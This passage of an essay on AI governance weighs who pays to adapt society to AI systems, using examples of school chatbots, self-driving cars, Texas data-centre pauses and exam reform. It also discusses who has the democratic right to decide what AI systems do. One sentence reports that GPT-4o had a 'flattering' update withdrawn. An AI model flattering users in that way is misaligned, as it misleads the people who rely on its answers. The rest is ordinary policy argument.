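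They argue that issuing a new model card with every version would not be enough. Model cards don't record why the designers chose a particular method or what they expected from it. People also use many models through an interface that stays the same when the company replaces the model behind it.

Gilbert and colleagues wrote a full example of a Reward Report for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot from Meta, and others for a game-playing system, a film recommender and a traffic control project. They also set up a public repository where other people can contribute reports. Lambert and colleagues later recommended Reward Reports for RLHF, so that developers could check whether a trained model matches the goals in their instructions to raters. This use is sensible, but the recommendation isn't independent, since Lambert and both colleagues had helped write the original proposal.

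The examples show that people outside a company can fill in the template. A report is more likely to change a decision if the people running the system write it and someone else can act on it. At each revision, the company behind the everyday chatbot would have to record that tenants now use the chatbot to fight evictions, whether the company intends to serve them, and which tests of legal advice the new version has passed. If the company had run no such tests, it would at least have to record that.

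## Whether society should spend limited resources adapting to a system

A company can record in a Reward Report that tenants now use its chatbot to fight evictions. The courts then have to decide whether to train clerks to spot invented precedents, and the city has to decide whether to keep paying for legal aid. Such societal adaptation uses up public money, electricity, skilled labour, institutional attention and time.

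Money and electricity have prices, so people usually keep track of them, but attention is easier to overlook. A school board that meets ten times a year and spends three meetings on chatbots has seven left for reading scores, buses and leaking roofs. Time is the hardest of these resources to replace, because a city that suddenly needs more electricians or a new power line has to wait for them even if it can pay.

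All these resources have other uses. The *opportunity cost* of adapting to a system is what the best of those uses would have produced. A society could therefore gain by adapting and still be making a mistake, if it would have gained more by doing something else.

### Four possible responses

Suppose a vendor offers a school district a chatbot. The district can *adapt* to it, for instance by having pupils write graded essays in class. It can ask the vendor to *change the system* so that the chatbot gives hints instead of finished essays. It can *restrict its use*, perhaps to teachers planning lessons. Or it can *decline* the chatbot and spend the money on something else, which buyers can still do after a developer has decided to build.

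A district can combine these responses, but adaptation tends to come first because it can happen without a decision. Changing, restricting or declining a system takes someone with the authority to do it. If nobody acts, teachers start rewriting their assignments in their own time, and because each of them spends a few hours on it, these hours never appear in a budget.

An example with invented figures for one school year shows how much this can matter. The chatbot would save teachers preparation time and give pupils extra help, which the district values at 9,000 hours of ordinary staff work. But teachers could no longer tell from homework what pupils can do, so staff would have to write and supervise new assessments. That would take 5,000 hours on the timesheets, so the district would appear to gain 4,000.

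But the district's tutors would do this work, and the same 5,000 hours spent tutoring would be worth 8,000 ordinary staff hours. The district's real gain from adapting is therefore 1,000 staff hours.

Alternatively, the vendor could make the chatbot give hints and show teachers each pupil's drafts. Homework would still work as a check, and the tutors could keep tutoring. This change would take 2,000 hours of work and make the chatbot less useful, reducing the benefit to 7,500 hours, for a net gain of 5,500. A district that only asked whether adapting was worthwhile would correctly answer yes, but it would miss a gain more than five times as large.

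| Option | Benefit | Cost | Net gain | Who pays | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapt the schools | 9,000 | 8,000 | 1,000 | Pupils who lose their tutoring | Teachers, other pupils, and a vendor that sells its product unchanged |
| Change the chatbot | 7,500 | 2,000 | 5,500 | The vendor, or the district through a higher price | Teachers and pupils, including those with tutors |
| Restrict it to lesson planning | 4,000 | 500 | 3,500 | Staff who enforce the limit, and pupils who go without its help | Teachers |
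| Decline it | 0 | 0 | 0 | The vendor loses a sale, and teachers lose the time savings | Pupils with tutors keep them |

The net gains also don't show how unevenly the losses fall. Suppose the district has 6,000 pupils, all of whom benefit equally, and the tutoring goes to the 200 who are furthest behind. If the district adapts, each pupil gains help worth 1.5 hours, but each of the 200 loses tutoring worth 40 hours. The total still rises by 1,000 hours. The district could in principle compensate the 200 out of what everyone else gains, but unless it does, it has taken help away from those who need it most to give most pupils a small convenience.

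Changing the chatbot does not necessarily protect them either. If the vendor passes the whole cost on to the district and the district pays for it by cutting tutoring, each of the 200 loses tutoring worth 10 hours. They would be better off if the vendor absorbed the cost or the district cut something else.

The vendor may well refuse to make the change, because it would have to do the work, while other people do the adapting. Refusing is especially wasteful if many schools buy the same product. If 100 identical districts adapt, they give up tutoring worth 800,000 hours. The vendor would need to redesign the chatbot only once, which would take 2,000 hours, and each district would lose 1,500 hours, for a total of 152,000. A single district has little power to demand the redesign, but 100 districts buying together might have enough.

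### When capabilities spread anyway

The best argument for adaptation is that the other options stop working once enough people can build or obtain similar systems. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument about the risks of advanced AI. It defines adaptation as adjusting society to reduce the expected harm from AI, taking as given which capabilities exist and how they spread. Adaptation can also mean making better use of a technology, but the paper focuses on preventing harm.

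Bernardi and colleagues' evidence is mostly about cost. The computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 language model in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that, and by 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models, each with more computing power than GPT-3 had required. Supervising every small developer would be difficult, and Bernardi and colleagues think it would also be undesirable. Safeguards built into models do not solve this problem, since some developers leave them out and people who have a copy of a model can often remove them cheaply.

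Restrictions can also block good uses. Removing a model's knowledge of virology might make it less useful to a terrorist, but it would also make the model less useful to students and to scientists fighting disease. If society were better prepared for an attack, it could accept the risk of leaving more of that knowledge in.

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, a first harm follows, and that harm has wider effects. Changing a model or limiting its release acts on the first two stages, and adaptation acts on the other three. For example, criminals might use a language model to write convincing emails that trick a weapons manufacturer's staff into revealing passwords. The company can make its staff's contact details harder to find (*avoidance*), train staff to recognise such emails (*defence*),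 and keep some false documents on its servers so that stolen files are less useful (*remedy*). Bernardi and colleagues also count a law against a harmful use as avoidance, so their idea of adaptation includes some restrictions on use.

The argument can reverse the result in the school example. Many pupils already have other chatbots on their phones, so their homework may have stopped being good evidence of what they can do before the vendor approached the district. If so, the district needs new assessments whichever option it chooses, and it should not count them against this product. Adapting is as good as changing the chatbot if 4,500 of the 8,000 would be necessary anyway, and it is the best option by 3,500 if all 8,000 would be.

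Whether society should spend limited resources adapting to a system depends heavily on whether the people deciding can control its spread. A school district cannot stop pupils from using chatbots at home, so it makes sense to treat that use as fixed. But it would be a mistake for the district to treat its own purchase of a system the same way, because it can decide what to buy. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to changing and restricting systems, and they want researchers to assess the cost-effectiveness of each measure. They do not claim that the measures in their examples are worth the money.

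Bernardi and colleagues also acknowledge that adapting well is hard. Society has to identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out, check whether it worked, and then start again. Countries took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and AI changes much faster than cigarettes did. Bernardi and colleagues call a society *resilient* if it has a strong capacity to go through this cycle. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes ways to measure resilience. Measurements would be useful partly because one place may easily absorb a system that would overwhelm another. For example, a school district with spare staff can rewrite its assessments without cutting tutoring, while one with unfilled vacancies has to cut something to make time.

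### Roads that suit the car

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Thomas Krendl Gilbert et al., 2022), which first proposed Reward Reports, gives reasons to be suspicious when a system's makers ask everyone else to adapt to it. One example is a company whose self-driving cars come to dominate a city.

The designers of self-driving cars first decide which signals the cars will respond to. At a four-way junction, human drivers use eye contact, hand gestures and horns to work out who goes next. A self-driving car might consider only how far away the other vehicles are, because distance is much easier to learn from. This may be good enough on a motorway, but in a city it leaves out some of the ways pedestrians and cyclists communicate, so they become a source of errors.

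The company can then teach the cars to read more signals, or it can ask the city to make people behave more predictably. The paper quotes Andrew Ng, then a board member of a self-driving company, who said that instead of building AI that could cope with someone on a pogo stick, companies should "partner with the government to ask people to be lawful and considerate". If cities agree, they use fences and fines to manage behaviour that the software would otherwise have to handle. Gilbert and his co-authors conclude that in such a case "roads are being privatized".

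The paper predicts several burdens on the public. If the company finds that certain roads are safer or faster for its fleet, the cars will wear out those roads, and the city will have to fill the potholes. Regulators, manufacturers and city departments may all end up supporting one firm's technical choices. The paper compares this to *monopsony*, a market with a single buyer, because all these people would in effect be supplying labour to one company. It also warns of regulatory capture, since an agency that depends on the fleet has a reason to redesign streets around what the cars' sensors can detect.

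The paper uses jaywalking as its historical precedent. When cars arrived, people came to see pedestrians as an obstacle to traffic, and pedestrians largely gave up control of the streets. Bernardi and colleagues instead treat the same history as a success for adaptation, because collisions with pedestrians in the United Kingdom rose and then fell, partly thanks to speed limits and safety campaigns.

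Both accounts are probably right. Speed limits saved lives once cars had taken over the streets, but collision counts don't measure what pedestrians lost. Children are safer now that they no longer play in the road, but they also have nowhere to play. Anyone who takes cars for granted when assessing these changes will count the gain in safety and miss the loss of a place to play.

The prediction about self-driving fleets is still a conjecture, and people may adapt in ways that don't suit the company. Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* describes a possible future in which pedestrians learn that self-driving cars always yield, so they cross wherever they like, children play basketball in the street, and the cars sit in gridlock. That city could reasonably pass tougher jaywalking laws or leave things as they are, depending on whom it thinks the streets are for.

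### Nurses who work for the software

This problem has already occurred on a smaller scale in Thai clinics. *AI in the "Real World"* (Okolo, 2020) describes Google's test there of software that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. Google had trained the software on high-quality images, and it could not handle the poorer ones that the clinics often produced. Nurses who already had too many patients had to take more photographs, so each visit took longer. Slow internet connections made matters worse. Patients who received a positive result had to take time off work and travel to a more distant clinic, even if the result was wrong.

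Google could have trained the software on photographs from clinics like these, or helped the clinics take better ones. Instead, the nurses did extra work to make up for a mismatch they had not caused, which shows how a developer's saving on training data can lengthen a nurse's day. Okolo argues that the developers would have foreseen this if they had involved nurses and patients before introducing the system. The software may still have been a good idea, since finding eye disease early can save a person's sight, but Okolo does not report how many hours were lost or how many cases were found.

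Some people reject this sort of calculation on principle. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Scandinavian workers in the 1970s insisted that technology must serve people, and never the reverse. Taken literally, this principle would require us to object to driving lessons, because they teach people to adapt to a machine. It works better as a rule about who has to justify the choice. The people who want nurses to retake photographs should have to show why changing the software would be worse, rather than nurses having to prove that retaking them is a burden.

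### Electricity in Texas

Texas is deciding in public how much of its power grid to devote to data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI systems, among other things. By August 2026, large consumers had asked the state's grid operator, ERCOT, for 474 gigawatts of power, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). About 90% of these requests came from data centres. The whole state has never used much more than 90 gigawatts at once, so even if only a tenth of the requested power were actually used, it would raise that peak by about half.

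On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered regulators to stop connecting new data centres to the grid until they had audited every project. Each applicant had to disclose its power and water use, its tax incentives, its owners and its plans to limit noise and traffic. ERCOT also postponed a study of how much power it could allocate to the first group of applicants. The order, one of the four responses, was a temporary restriction with large gaps. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026) noted that the order might not apply to data centres that generate all their own power or those in the roughly 50 counties outside ERCOT's grid.

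The order did produce information. Jacobs reports in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* that regulators had previously asked 377 data centre firms about their water and power use, and only 28 replied. When projects had to answer to get a grid connection, 93% of 465 did so, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The two groups are not identical, but the difference in response rates is too large for that to explain much of it. A government can learn much more about the water and power a project would use if it can refuse to connect it.

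Texas had already started to change who pays. A 2025 law makes large applicants cover most of the grid upgrades they need and accept being cut off in an emergency. They must also prove that they control a site and disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in the state. Under draft rules that National Law Review describes, a project that drops out would pay the costs the utility had incurred and get back only 20% of its remaining deposit. The other 80% would benefit electricity customers. This discourages speculative requests, which waste engineers' time if a grid operator plans for power stations nobody needs, even if it never builds them. The chair of the state's utility commission has said that much of the requested load will never arrive.

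A connection fee can't cover all of a data centre's effects on a city, as Abilene shows. Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*, reports that Oracle's representatives expect a data centre campus there to bring 1,000 long-term jobs and about $30 million a year for the city, even after a tax reduction, but the *Texas Tribune* put the number of people needed to run the campus at about 100. Rents in Abilene have risen by nearly 50%. A landlord there may be delighted with the data centre while a tenant pays higher rent because of it, and ERCOT's engineering study covers neither effect.

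The pause was less successful at making the state use what it had learned. In September, Abbott extended it to environmental permits. The state's environmental regulator went back to reviewing them as usual on 16 November, though ERCOT does not plan to report its full findings until 10 December. The first permit after the pause appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project. Campaigners complained that the regulator had not explained how the findings would affect its decisions. That seems fair, since the state had paused to find out what the projects would do to the places around them.

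The restrictions may soon return. Abbott lost his bid for re-election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who has promised to pause approvals until the legislature passes new laws. Companies that want to build will see this uncertainty as a cost, and delays are expensive. But so is a power line built for a data centre that never opens, and the state cannot easily use it for anything else.

### Exams after ChatGPT

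Schools and universities had less warning than ERCOT and no queue to manage. New York City's public schools, the largest district in the United States, blocked ChatGPT on their devices and networks in January 2023, a little over a month after its release, and reversed the decision that May. Pupils could still use ChatGPT on their own phones during the block, so it did little to restore homework as evidence of what they could do.

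Many teachers have since gone back to supervised writing. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2025 that sales of blue books, the thin booklets American students use for handwritten exams, had risen 80% over two academic years at the University of California, Berkeley, student store. The sales figures suggest that the change was widespread and that teachers were making it themselves, though they don't show whether the exams are any good.

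The booklets cost little, but the exams take a lot of time. A teacher with 120 pupils who replaces one essay with a fifteen-minute oral exam needs 30 hours to examine them all. In-class essays take up teaching time, and pupils lose practice at revising a longer piece over several weeks. Pupils who write slowly or have certain disabilities may do worse for reasons unrelated to what they know.

Some of this adaptation may be an improvement. A pupil who has to explain an argument aloud probably learns more than one who copies it from a website, as pupils did long before ChatGPT. Schools that had neglected assessment for years may benefit from having to think about it. But these benefits are a reason to reform exams, which schools could have done without a chatbot.

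### Collingridge's dilemma

These decisions are hard partly because people usually can't see a system's effects before they have arranged their lives around it. David Collingridge described this problem, now called *Collingridge's dilemma*, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are obvious, so many other things depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

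Collingridge gave the example of a British royal commission on the motor car in the early twentieth century, which thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads. The mistake was understandable, because motorways, commuter suburbs and heavy traffic did not yet exist. These were the car's important effects, and they later made cars hard to restrict.

Adaptation makes the second half of the dilemma worse. When the school district writes new assessments and lets its tutors go, the chatbot becomes more useful but also harder to give up. If the vendor triples its price two years later, the district should weigh the cost of hiring and training new tutors, but not the tutoring it has already lost, which no decision can bring back. Before adapting, the district could have left at no cost, and the vendor knows that it no longer can.

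Collingridge advised expecting mistakes and choosing options that are easy to correct. The district might try the chatbot in two schools for a year, keep its tutors, and insist on a contract that lets it leave. The other schools would then wait a year for any benefits. A small trial can also miss effects that appear only on a large scale, such as the traffic jams that a navigation app causes when thousands of drivers follow the same shortcut. And a trial helps only where someone can control the rollout, as a district can with its own chatbot but not with ChatGPT.

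### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

Individuals can also become dependent on a system without any institution deciding that they should. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed several older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, whose flattering update it had withdrawn that April. Many users protested. Some had built their working routines around GPT-4o, and others had come to treat it as a companion and described losing it as something like a bereavement. Within days, OpenAI restored access for paying subscribers. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that suddenly removing models people relied on in their work had been a mistake.

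OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that was still hundreds of thousands of people, and some of them protested again.

The protests show that withdrawing a system can hurt people who had adapted to it, even if the company has good reasons and offers a more capable replacement. They do not show whether the model was good for these users or had harmed them by making them dependent. A person may grieve for a source of real comfort or for a habit that was doing them no good, and the protests would look much the same.

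The small number of remaining users also weighs against reading Collingridge too pessimistically. Most people switched models within six months, apparently without much trouble, so reversal was very hard only for a few. OpenAI could have made it easier for them by giving longer notice or helping them move their routines elsewhere. Better still, it could have warned people from the start that any particular model would be temporary. A company that encourages people to rely on a system makes it harder for them if it later changes its mind.

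### Buying time to adapt

Adaptation takes time, so the speed of AI development affects whether adapting is worthwhile. The school example covered a single year, in which changing the chatbot was clearly better. If the benefits continue every year and the new assessments stay useful, then after four years adapting will have brought the district 36,000 in benefits at a cost of 8,000, and changing the chatbot will have brought 30,000 at a cost of 2,000. Both options then have a net gain of 28,000, and adapting is ahead in later years.

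If a new model makes the assessments useless every year, the district never reaches that point, because it spends the 8,000 again each year and gains only 1,000. Rapid progress therefore weakens the case for adapting to any particular system, even if each new system is better than the last and none is dangerous.

This is one way to understand the calls some industry leaders made in 2026 to slow AI down. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Such a slowdown would, among other things, give schools, courts and power companies time to catch up. Bernardi and colleagues had earlier made a more modest proposal, asking companies to release their most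 advanced systems in stages so that society has longer to prepare for each one.

Others oppose slowing down. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The main argument against a slowdown is that delay also has an opportunity cost. In the school example, waiting a year for the improved chatbot would cost the district 5,500, and delaying a medical system could lead to preventable deaths. A country that slows down alone may also end up adapting to systems that other countries built.

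Slowing the development of frontier AI would also do little about systems that people already have. Pupils can hand in essays written by last year's models, so delaying next year's models wouldn't help a school with that problem. The delay would help more if it gave the school time to deal with this disruption before the next one arrived.

Whether extra time is worthwhile depends on what people would do with it. Texas used its pause to collect answers from hundreds of projects, then began issuing permits again before ERCOT had reported what those answers meant. People who call for more time would be more persuasive if they named the institutions that need it, what those institutions would change, and how long that would take. Nobody can say how long society as a whole needs, but a school district could say that it needs two years to write and test new assessments. A pause without a specific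 task may leave everyone as unprepared as before.

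## Who has the right to settle these questions

Texans could vote out the governor who paused new data centres, and they did, though the pause may not have been their reason. The woman asking about her rent cannot vote out the people who decided what her chatbot may tell her. She can complain to the agency, which can complain to the AI company. Whether anyone owes her more than that depends on who has the right to decide whom a system serves, what it is for and how far everyone else should adapt to it.

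### Who decides in late 2026

Developers mostly settle these questions, because they write the behaviour specifications, recruit the raters and choose the prompts. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) follows a system from the decision to build it through data collection, labelling and the choice of training objective, and observes that a small number of people usually make the important choices. Customers then choose among the uses the developer allows, as the agency did when it limited its chatbot to housing benefit. Investors rarely care how a chatbot answers one question, but they decide which companies can afford to train large models, and a company that needs their money has to show them profitable purposes.

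Legislatures and regulators set the outer limits on these choices. The European Union attaches legal duties to a system's intended purpose, while the US federal government has mostly asked companies for voluntary commitments. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for examining the most advanced models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 29 September, he and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to put internal controls on its models, have a team check those controls, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee this work.

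Trump called the AI accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the White House announced on 3 December that the companies had agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and that their board committees would aim to review compliance by 31 January 2027.

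The accord leaves the three questions with the companies. Its text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, makes each company responsible for its own technology and calls for controls to ensure that this technology "behaves as intended", but the company decides what is intended. If the agency told its chatbot never to mention the exception to the income limit, and the chatbot obeyed, an auditor checking for hacking or help with biological weapons would find nothing wrong. The accord adds that it may make sense to turn these steps into law later. Meanwhile, a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials is to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and AI companies, and to report around the beginning of February, though being consulted does not give these groups a share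 in the decision.

### The democratic argument

Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position: The Right to AI*, claim such a share for everyone. They adapt the "right to the city", an idea from the French philosopher Henri Lefebvre, and treat AI as part of a society's infrastructure, which the people who live with it should help to govern. Their conclusion is a common one, and the usual argument for it has three premises:

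1. AI systems shape people's lives.
2. Reasonable people disagree about the values these systems should follow.
3. No expert knowledge resolves that disagreement.

Therefore, the people affected should share in the decision.

The first premise is false of a spam filter, but it can also be doubted for systems that do matter. The philosopher Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, denies that AI calls for a new kind of democratic legitimation. According to Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, he argues that AI never has a pervasive impact by itself, because it always belongs to an institution that already had the power. This fits the benefits chatbot well, since the agency could turn claimants away long before it bought any software. Wielinga and Buijsman reply that social networks and search engines exist only because of their algorithms,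 so no older institution held their power. It seems that no older institution held the power of a general chatbot either, since it advises tenants, pupils and lonely people all at once.

People may also agree about values more than the second premise suggests. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, points out that most people accept core elements of well-being such as health, shelter, education and friendship. But this agreement does not settle how to trade one person's share of these goods against another's. The landlord, the officials and the other claimants can all want families to keep their homes and still disagree about whether the chatbot should mention an exception that makes the queue longer.

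One objection to the third premise is that experts know a great deal that the public doesn't. A welfare lawyer can estimate how often claims under the exception succeed, but she cannot work out from this how many extra days other people should wait so that one family keeps its home. Some people hope that philosophers, perhaps with the help of AI, will eventually find the correct moral theory. Gabriel answers that whoever found it still could not convince everyone else by evidence and reasoning alone, so building it into a powerful technology would mean imposing it on them.

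That reply defends the premise about values, but voters also have to judge facts. In an essay for Publix, a writer whose book *Democratizing AI* is forthcoming reports constantly hearing that democracies are slow, change course capriciously, fall for misinformation and ignore technical advice. These are good reasons to inform people before they decide and to let the lawyer estimate success rates, but they don't give the lawyer a better claim than anyone else to decide what the waiting is worth.

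Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. A newspaper shapes people's lives and takes sides on questions that no expert can settle, yet few people think its readers should vote on its editorials. The argument also needs the principle that nobody may settle such a question for equals who have no practical way to avoid the result. This principle does not cover newspapers, because readers can buy another one or none. It does cover the housing agency's chatbot, because the woman asking about her rent has no other agency to use. For a general chatbot with several competitors, the argument gets stronger as people depend on it more and the competitors become more alike.

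Masley worries in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?* that people who want "democratic" AI are looking for the good values that the majority supposedly holds, so that they can push everyone else to live by them. Some may be. But if reasonable people disagree about how to live, a majority has no more right than a company to prescribe one answer. Tone, humour and religious advice can vary from user to user, which leaves fewer questions that everyone has to settle together.

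### Better decisions, fair treatment and consent

People may accept the conclusion for quite different reasons. Suppose the agency asks a panel of claimants to help decide what its chatbot should say.

One reason is that the panel may improve the chatbot. Claimants know which letters confuse people, and they know that someone whose pay has just dropped often can't prove it for weeks. Wielinga and Buijsman find that much of the writing on the subject relies on such benefits. These arguments are easy to test, but they are also easy to defeat, because nobody would need the panel if a survey or a clever engineer could produce an equally good chatbot.

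Wielinga and Buijsman prefer a reason that doesn't depend on the result. They argue that people who shape the conditions of others' lives should treat them as equals, which includes hearing them and taking what they say seriously. They draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who described *domination* as some people determining the conditions of others' actions while those others have no comparable influence in return. Under this view, an agency wrongs claimants if it never listens to them, even if the rules it writes for them are perfect.

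Wielinga and Buijsman also cite some evidence that people care about this. In a 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues, groups used an algorithm that divided goods among their members. Participants did not think the algorithm fairer after having it explained, but they did after trying out changes and discussing alternatives, even though 80% of the groups kept its division. Perhaps they valued having a say, but as Wielinga and Buijsman admit, they may instead have discovered that no other division was better. And a feeling of fairness is only weak evidence of fairness, since a company could produce the feeling by holding a meeting and then ignoring what people said.

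The remaining reason is consent, which matters most when a rule binds people who dislike it. Gabriel argues that voting can show both that someone has a good justification for a principle and that people have actively endorsed it, and that their endorsement makes the principle binding in a way it otherwise would not be. He thinks less powerful systems may not need such endorsement, but those that make decisions on a national or international scale may. Even then, people who lose a vote consent, at most, to the way the decision was made.

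Each of these reasons requires different participants. To improve the chatbot, the agency should invite claimants who know the system well. To treat people fairly, it should seek out those with the most at stake and those whom officials usually ignore. Consent requires an equal say, at least through representatives, for everyone bound by the rules, including taxpayers who will never claim. A panel of a dozen claimants could serve the first two aims well and still have no authority to spend public money.

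Wielinga and Buijsman warn that claimants who take part may end up working for free to make a product easier to sell. They suggest paying participants. They also recognise that some people who are too ill to work will be too ill to sit on a panel, so somebody will have to represent them in another way.

### Predicting an election perfectly

Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, imagine an AI that can always predict who will win an election. They argue that the country would still have to hold the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. They use the comparison to explain why people should keep choosing research priorities even if an AI understood human values perfectly. It also separates this reason for public control of AI from reasons that depend on AI misjudging what people want.

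Suppose a machine that everyone knows is never wrong predicts that Smith will beat Jones by 52% to 48%. If elections are valuable only because they produce good results, the country can cancel this one and save the money. Most people would object, perhaps partly because they know that in real politics forecasts fail and rulers cancel elections for reasons other than saving money. They may remain suspicious even when told to assume that the machine is perfect.

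A man borrows his neighbour's car without asking because he knows she would have said yes. She has lost nothing, but she can reasonably be annoyed, since the decision to lend it was hers. She would have no reason to complain if she had told him years ago to take it whenever he liked.

A town could similarly vote to let the machine settle minor questions, as long as any thousand residents can demand a real ballot. This seems legitimate, although most of the town's decisions would then come from predictions. So the process matters apart from its result, mainly because it keeps citizens in control. They can change their minds, refuse an answer and take back the power to decide. Heidari and Mohseni reach a similar position about research. They welcome proposals from AI if people set the standards for judging them, can give reasons for accepting them and keep real authority to reject them. They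 would reserve full deliberation for important decisions.

They also question whether there is always something to predict. Following the philosopher Philip Kitcher, they hold that people settle what is significant by deliberating, so their values are not fixed facts that a machine could discover. Even if a perfect machine could predict the deliberation too, as a sceptic might answer, citizens would have to live by the conclusion of a discussion they never had. The machine might predict that a citizen would change her mind after hearing a claimant speak, for example, but she would not have heard him.

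If a reward model were trained on the judgments of an entire public and made no errors, its owner could accurately predict which replies the public would choose. The public would still have no control over the owner, who could retrain the system on something else the next month. Better prediction can therefore satisfy people who care only about results, but it doesn't give the owner the public's consent.

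### Principles that people with different moral views could accept

Gabriel, a philosopher, looks for principles that people could regard as fair without first agreeing about morality. He considers the problem of alignment "political not metaphysical", and he borrows much of his method from John Rawls, who looked for such principles for the laws of a state.

One possibility is an *overlapping consensus*, in which people support the same principle for different reasons. Human rights are Gabriel's main example. Some people defend these rights because they hold human life sacred, others because they think states owe them to their citizens, and others because the rights have worked. An AI system that respected human rights would not impose a single philosophy. But the rights with the widest support, those against violence and interference, rule out certain acts and give little guidance about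 the rest. Rights to food, housing or health care would give designers more guidance, but they have much less support in practice. Human rights also mainly govern how states treat individuals, so someone has to work out what they require of a chatbot.

Agreement on principles can also be less complete than it looks. Gabriel cites a 2019 analysis of 84 ethical codes for AI that found convergence on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. The largest share of the codes came from companies, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented. The people who wrote them also interpreted the principles differently. For example, an agency may call its chatbot fair because it gives every claimant the same short reply, while a claimants' organisation calls it unfair because people entitled to money don't get it.

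Gabriel also considers Rawls's *veil of ignorance*. People behind the veil choose principles without knowing who they are or what they believe, so nobody can favour themselves. In the case of the benefits chatbot, each of them could turn out to be the woman, her landlord, someone further back in the queue or the official who reads the claims. They would probably reject the warm reply, which wastes almost everybody's time. Gabriel thinks people behind the veil would want AI to be safe and, more tentatively, that they would want it to be open to human control. They might also object to large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. The strongest version of this objection would require AI to benefit the world's worst-off people before anyone could call it aligned.

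However, nobody has ever stood behind the veil, so someone has to imagine what people there would choose, and a libertarian and a socialist will imagine different choices. Because nobody actually makes this choice, the result can help justify a principle but can't show that anyone has accepted it. Gabriel therefore also considers voting and public discussion, and thinks that the approaches can be combined. People could use the veil to propose principles and then vote on whether to adopt them. Impossibility theorems rule out a perfect voting rule, but Gabriel agrees with Amartya Sen that people can still design reasonable ones.

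Gabriel adds that whatever process people use should cope with widespread moral error. Majorities in the past accepted serious injustices, and today's majorities may be doing the same, so he warns against tying AI too closely to current opinion. He returned to fairness in a 2025 article with Geoff Keeling, *A Matter of Principle?*, whose subtitle describes alignment as "the fair treatment of claims". Unlike an instruction, a claim can belong to someone who never uses the system, such as the landlord or a small child.

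### Customers, experts and companies

Perhaps people don't need to settle these questions collectively. If they can choose among chatbots, those who want warmth can pick a warm one and those who want bluntness can pick another, so a minority can get what it wants without winning a vote. People can also choose again every month, at almost no public expense.

Choosing a product is different from governing it. Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and colleagues make this point in *What's Democratic About 'Democratizing AI'?*, in response to companies that describe wider access as democratic. They give the example of a 1950s toy laboratory that let American children play with real uranium but gave their families no say over nuclear weapons. Similarly, a subscriber can stop using a chatbot she dislikes, but she can't prevent other people from using it in ways that change her children's school or bring invented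 precedents into her local court.

Expert regulation deals with some of what customers can't see or control. A regulator can order tests, compare products and keep working on a problem after press coverage ends. For the chatbot that tries to detect users in danger, the regulator could measure how many people at serious risk each setting finds and how many others it needlessly interrupts. Those figures can't settle how many interruptions are worth accepting to find one more person. Heidari and Mohseni face the same difficulty in science. They would leave methods to researchers and goals to the communities that research affects, but concede that deciding how much evidence is enough can be a question of both method and value. In practice, a regulator will make many of these choices itself, so it matters who appoints it and whether it has to explain its decisions.

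The last alternative is to let developers decide within the law, which is how most technologies have developed. Developers know their systems best and can correct mistakes quickly, and when something goes wrong it is clear whom to blame. If several companies make different choices, the public can compare the results, whereas one mistaken official rule would affect everyone. A company also has freedoms of its own, and being affected by its products doesn't give outsiders an equal vote on its research.

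Much depends on the words "within the law", because a legislature has to write the law and needs information that the companies hold. The companies are also rich enough to influence what the legislature does. Some political theorists would give more power to employees, who know what is happening inside the company and risk their jobs by objecting to it. That might reveal problems sooner, although employees also have an interest in the company's revenue. The White House accord offers a weaker version of discretion within the law, in which the companies have discretion before the law has been written.

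### The case for existing institutions

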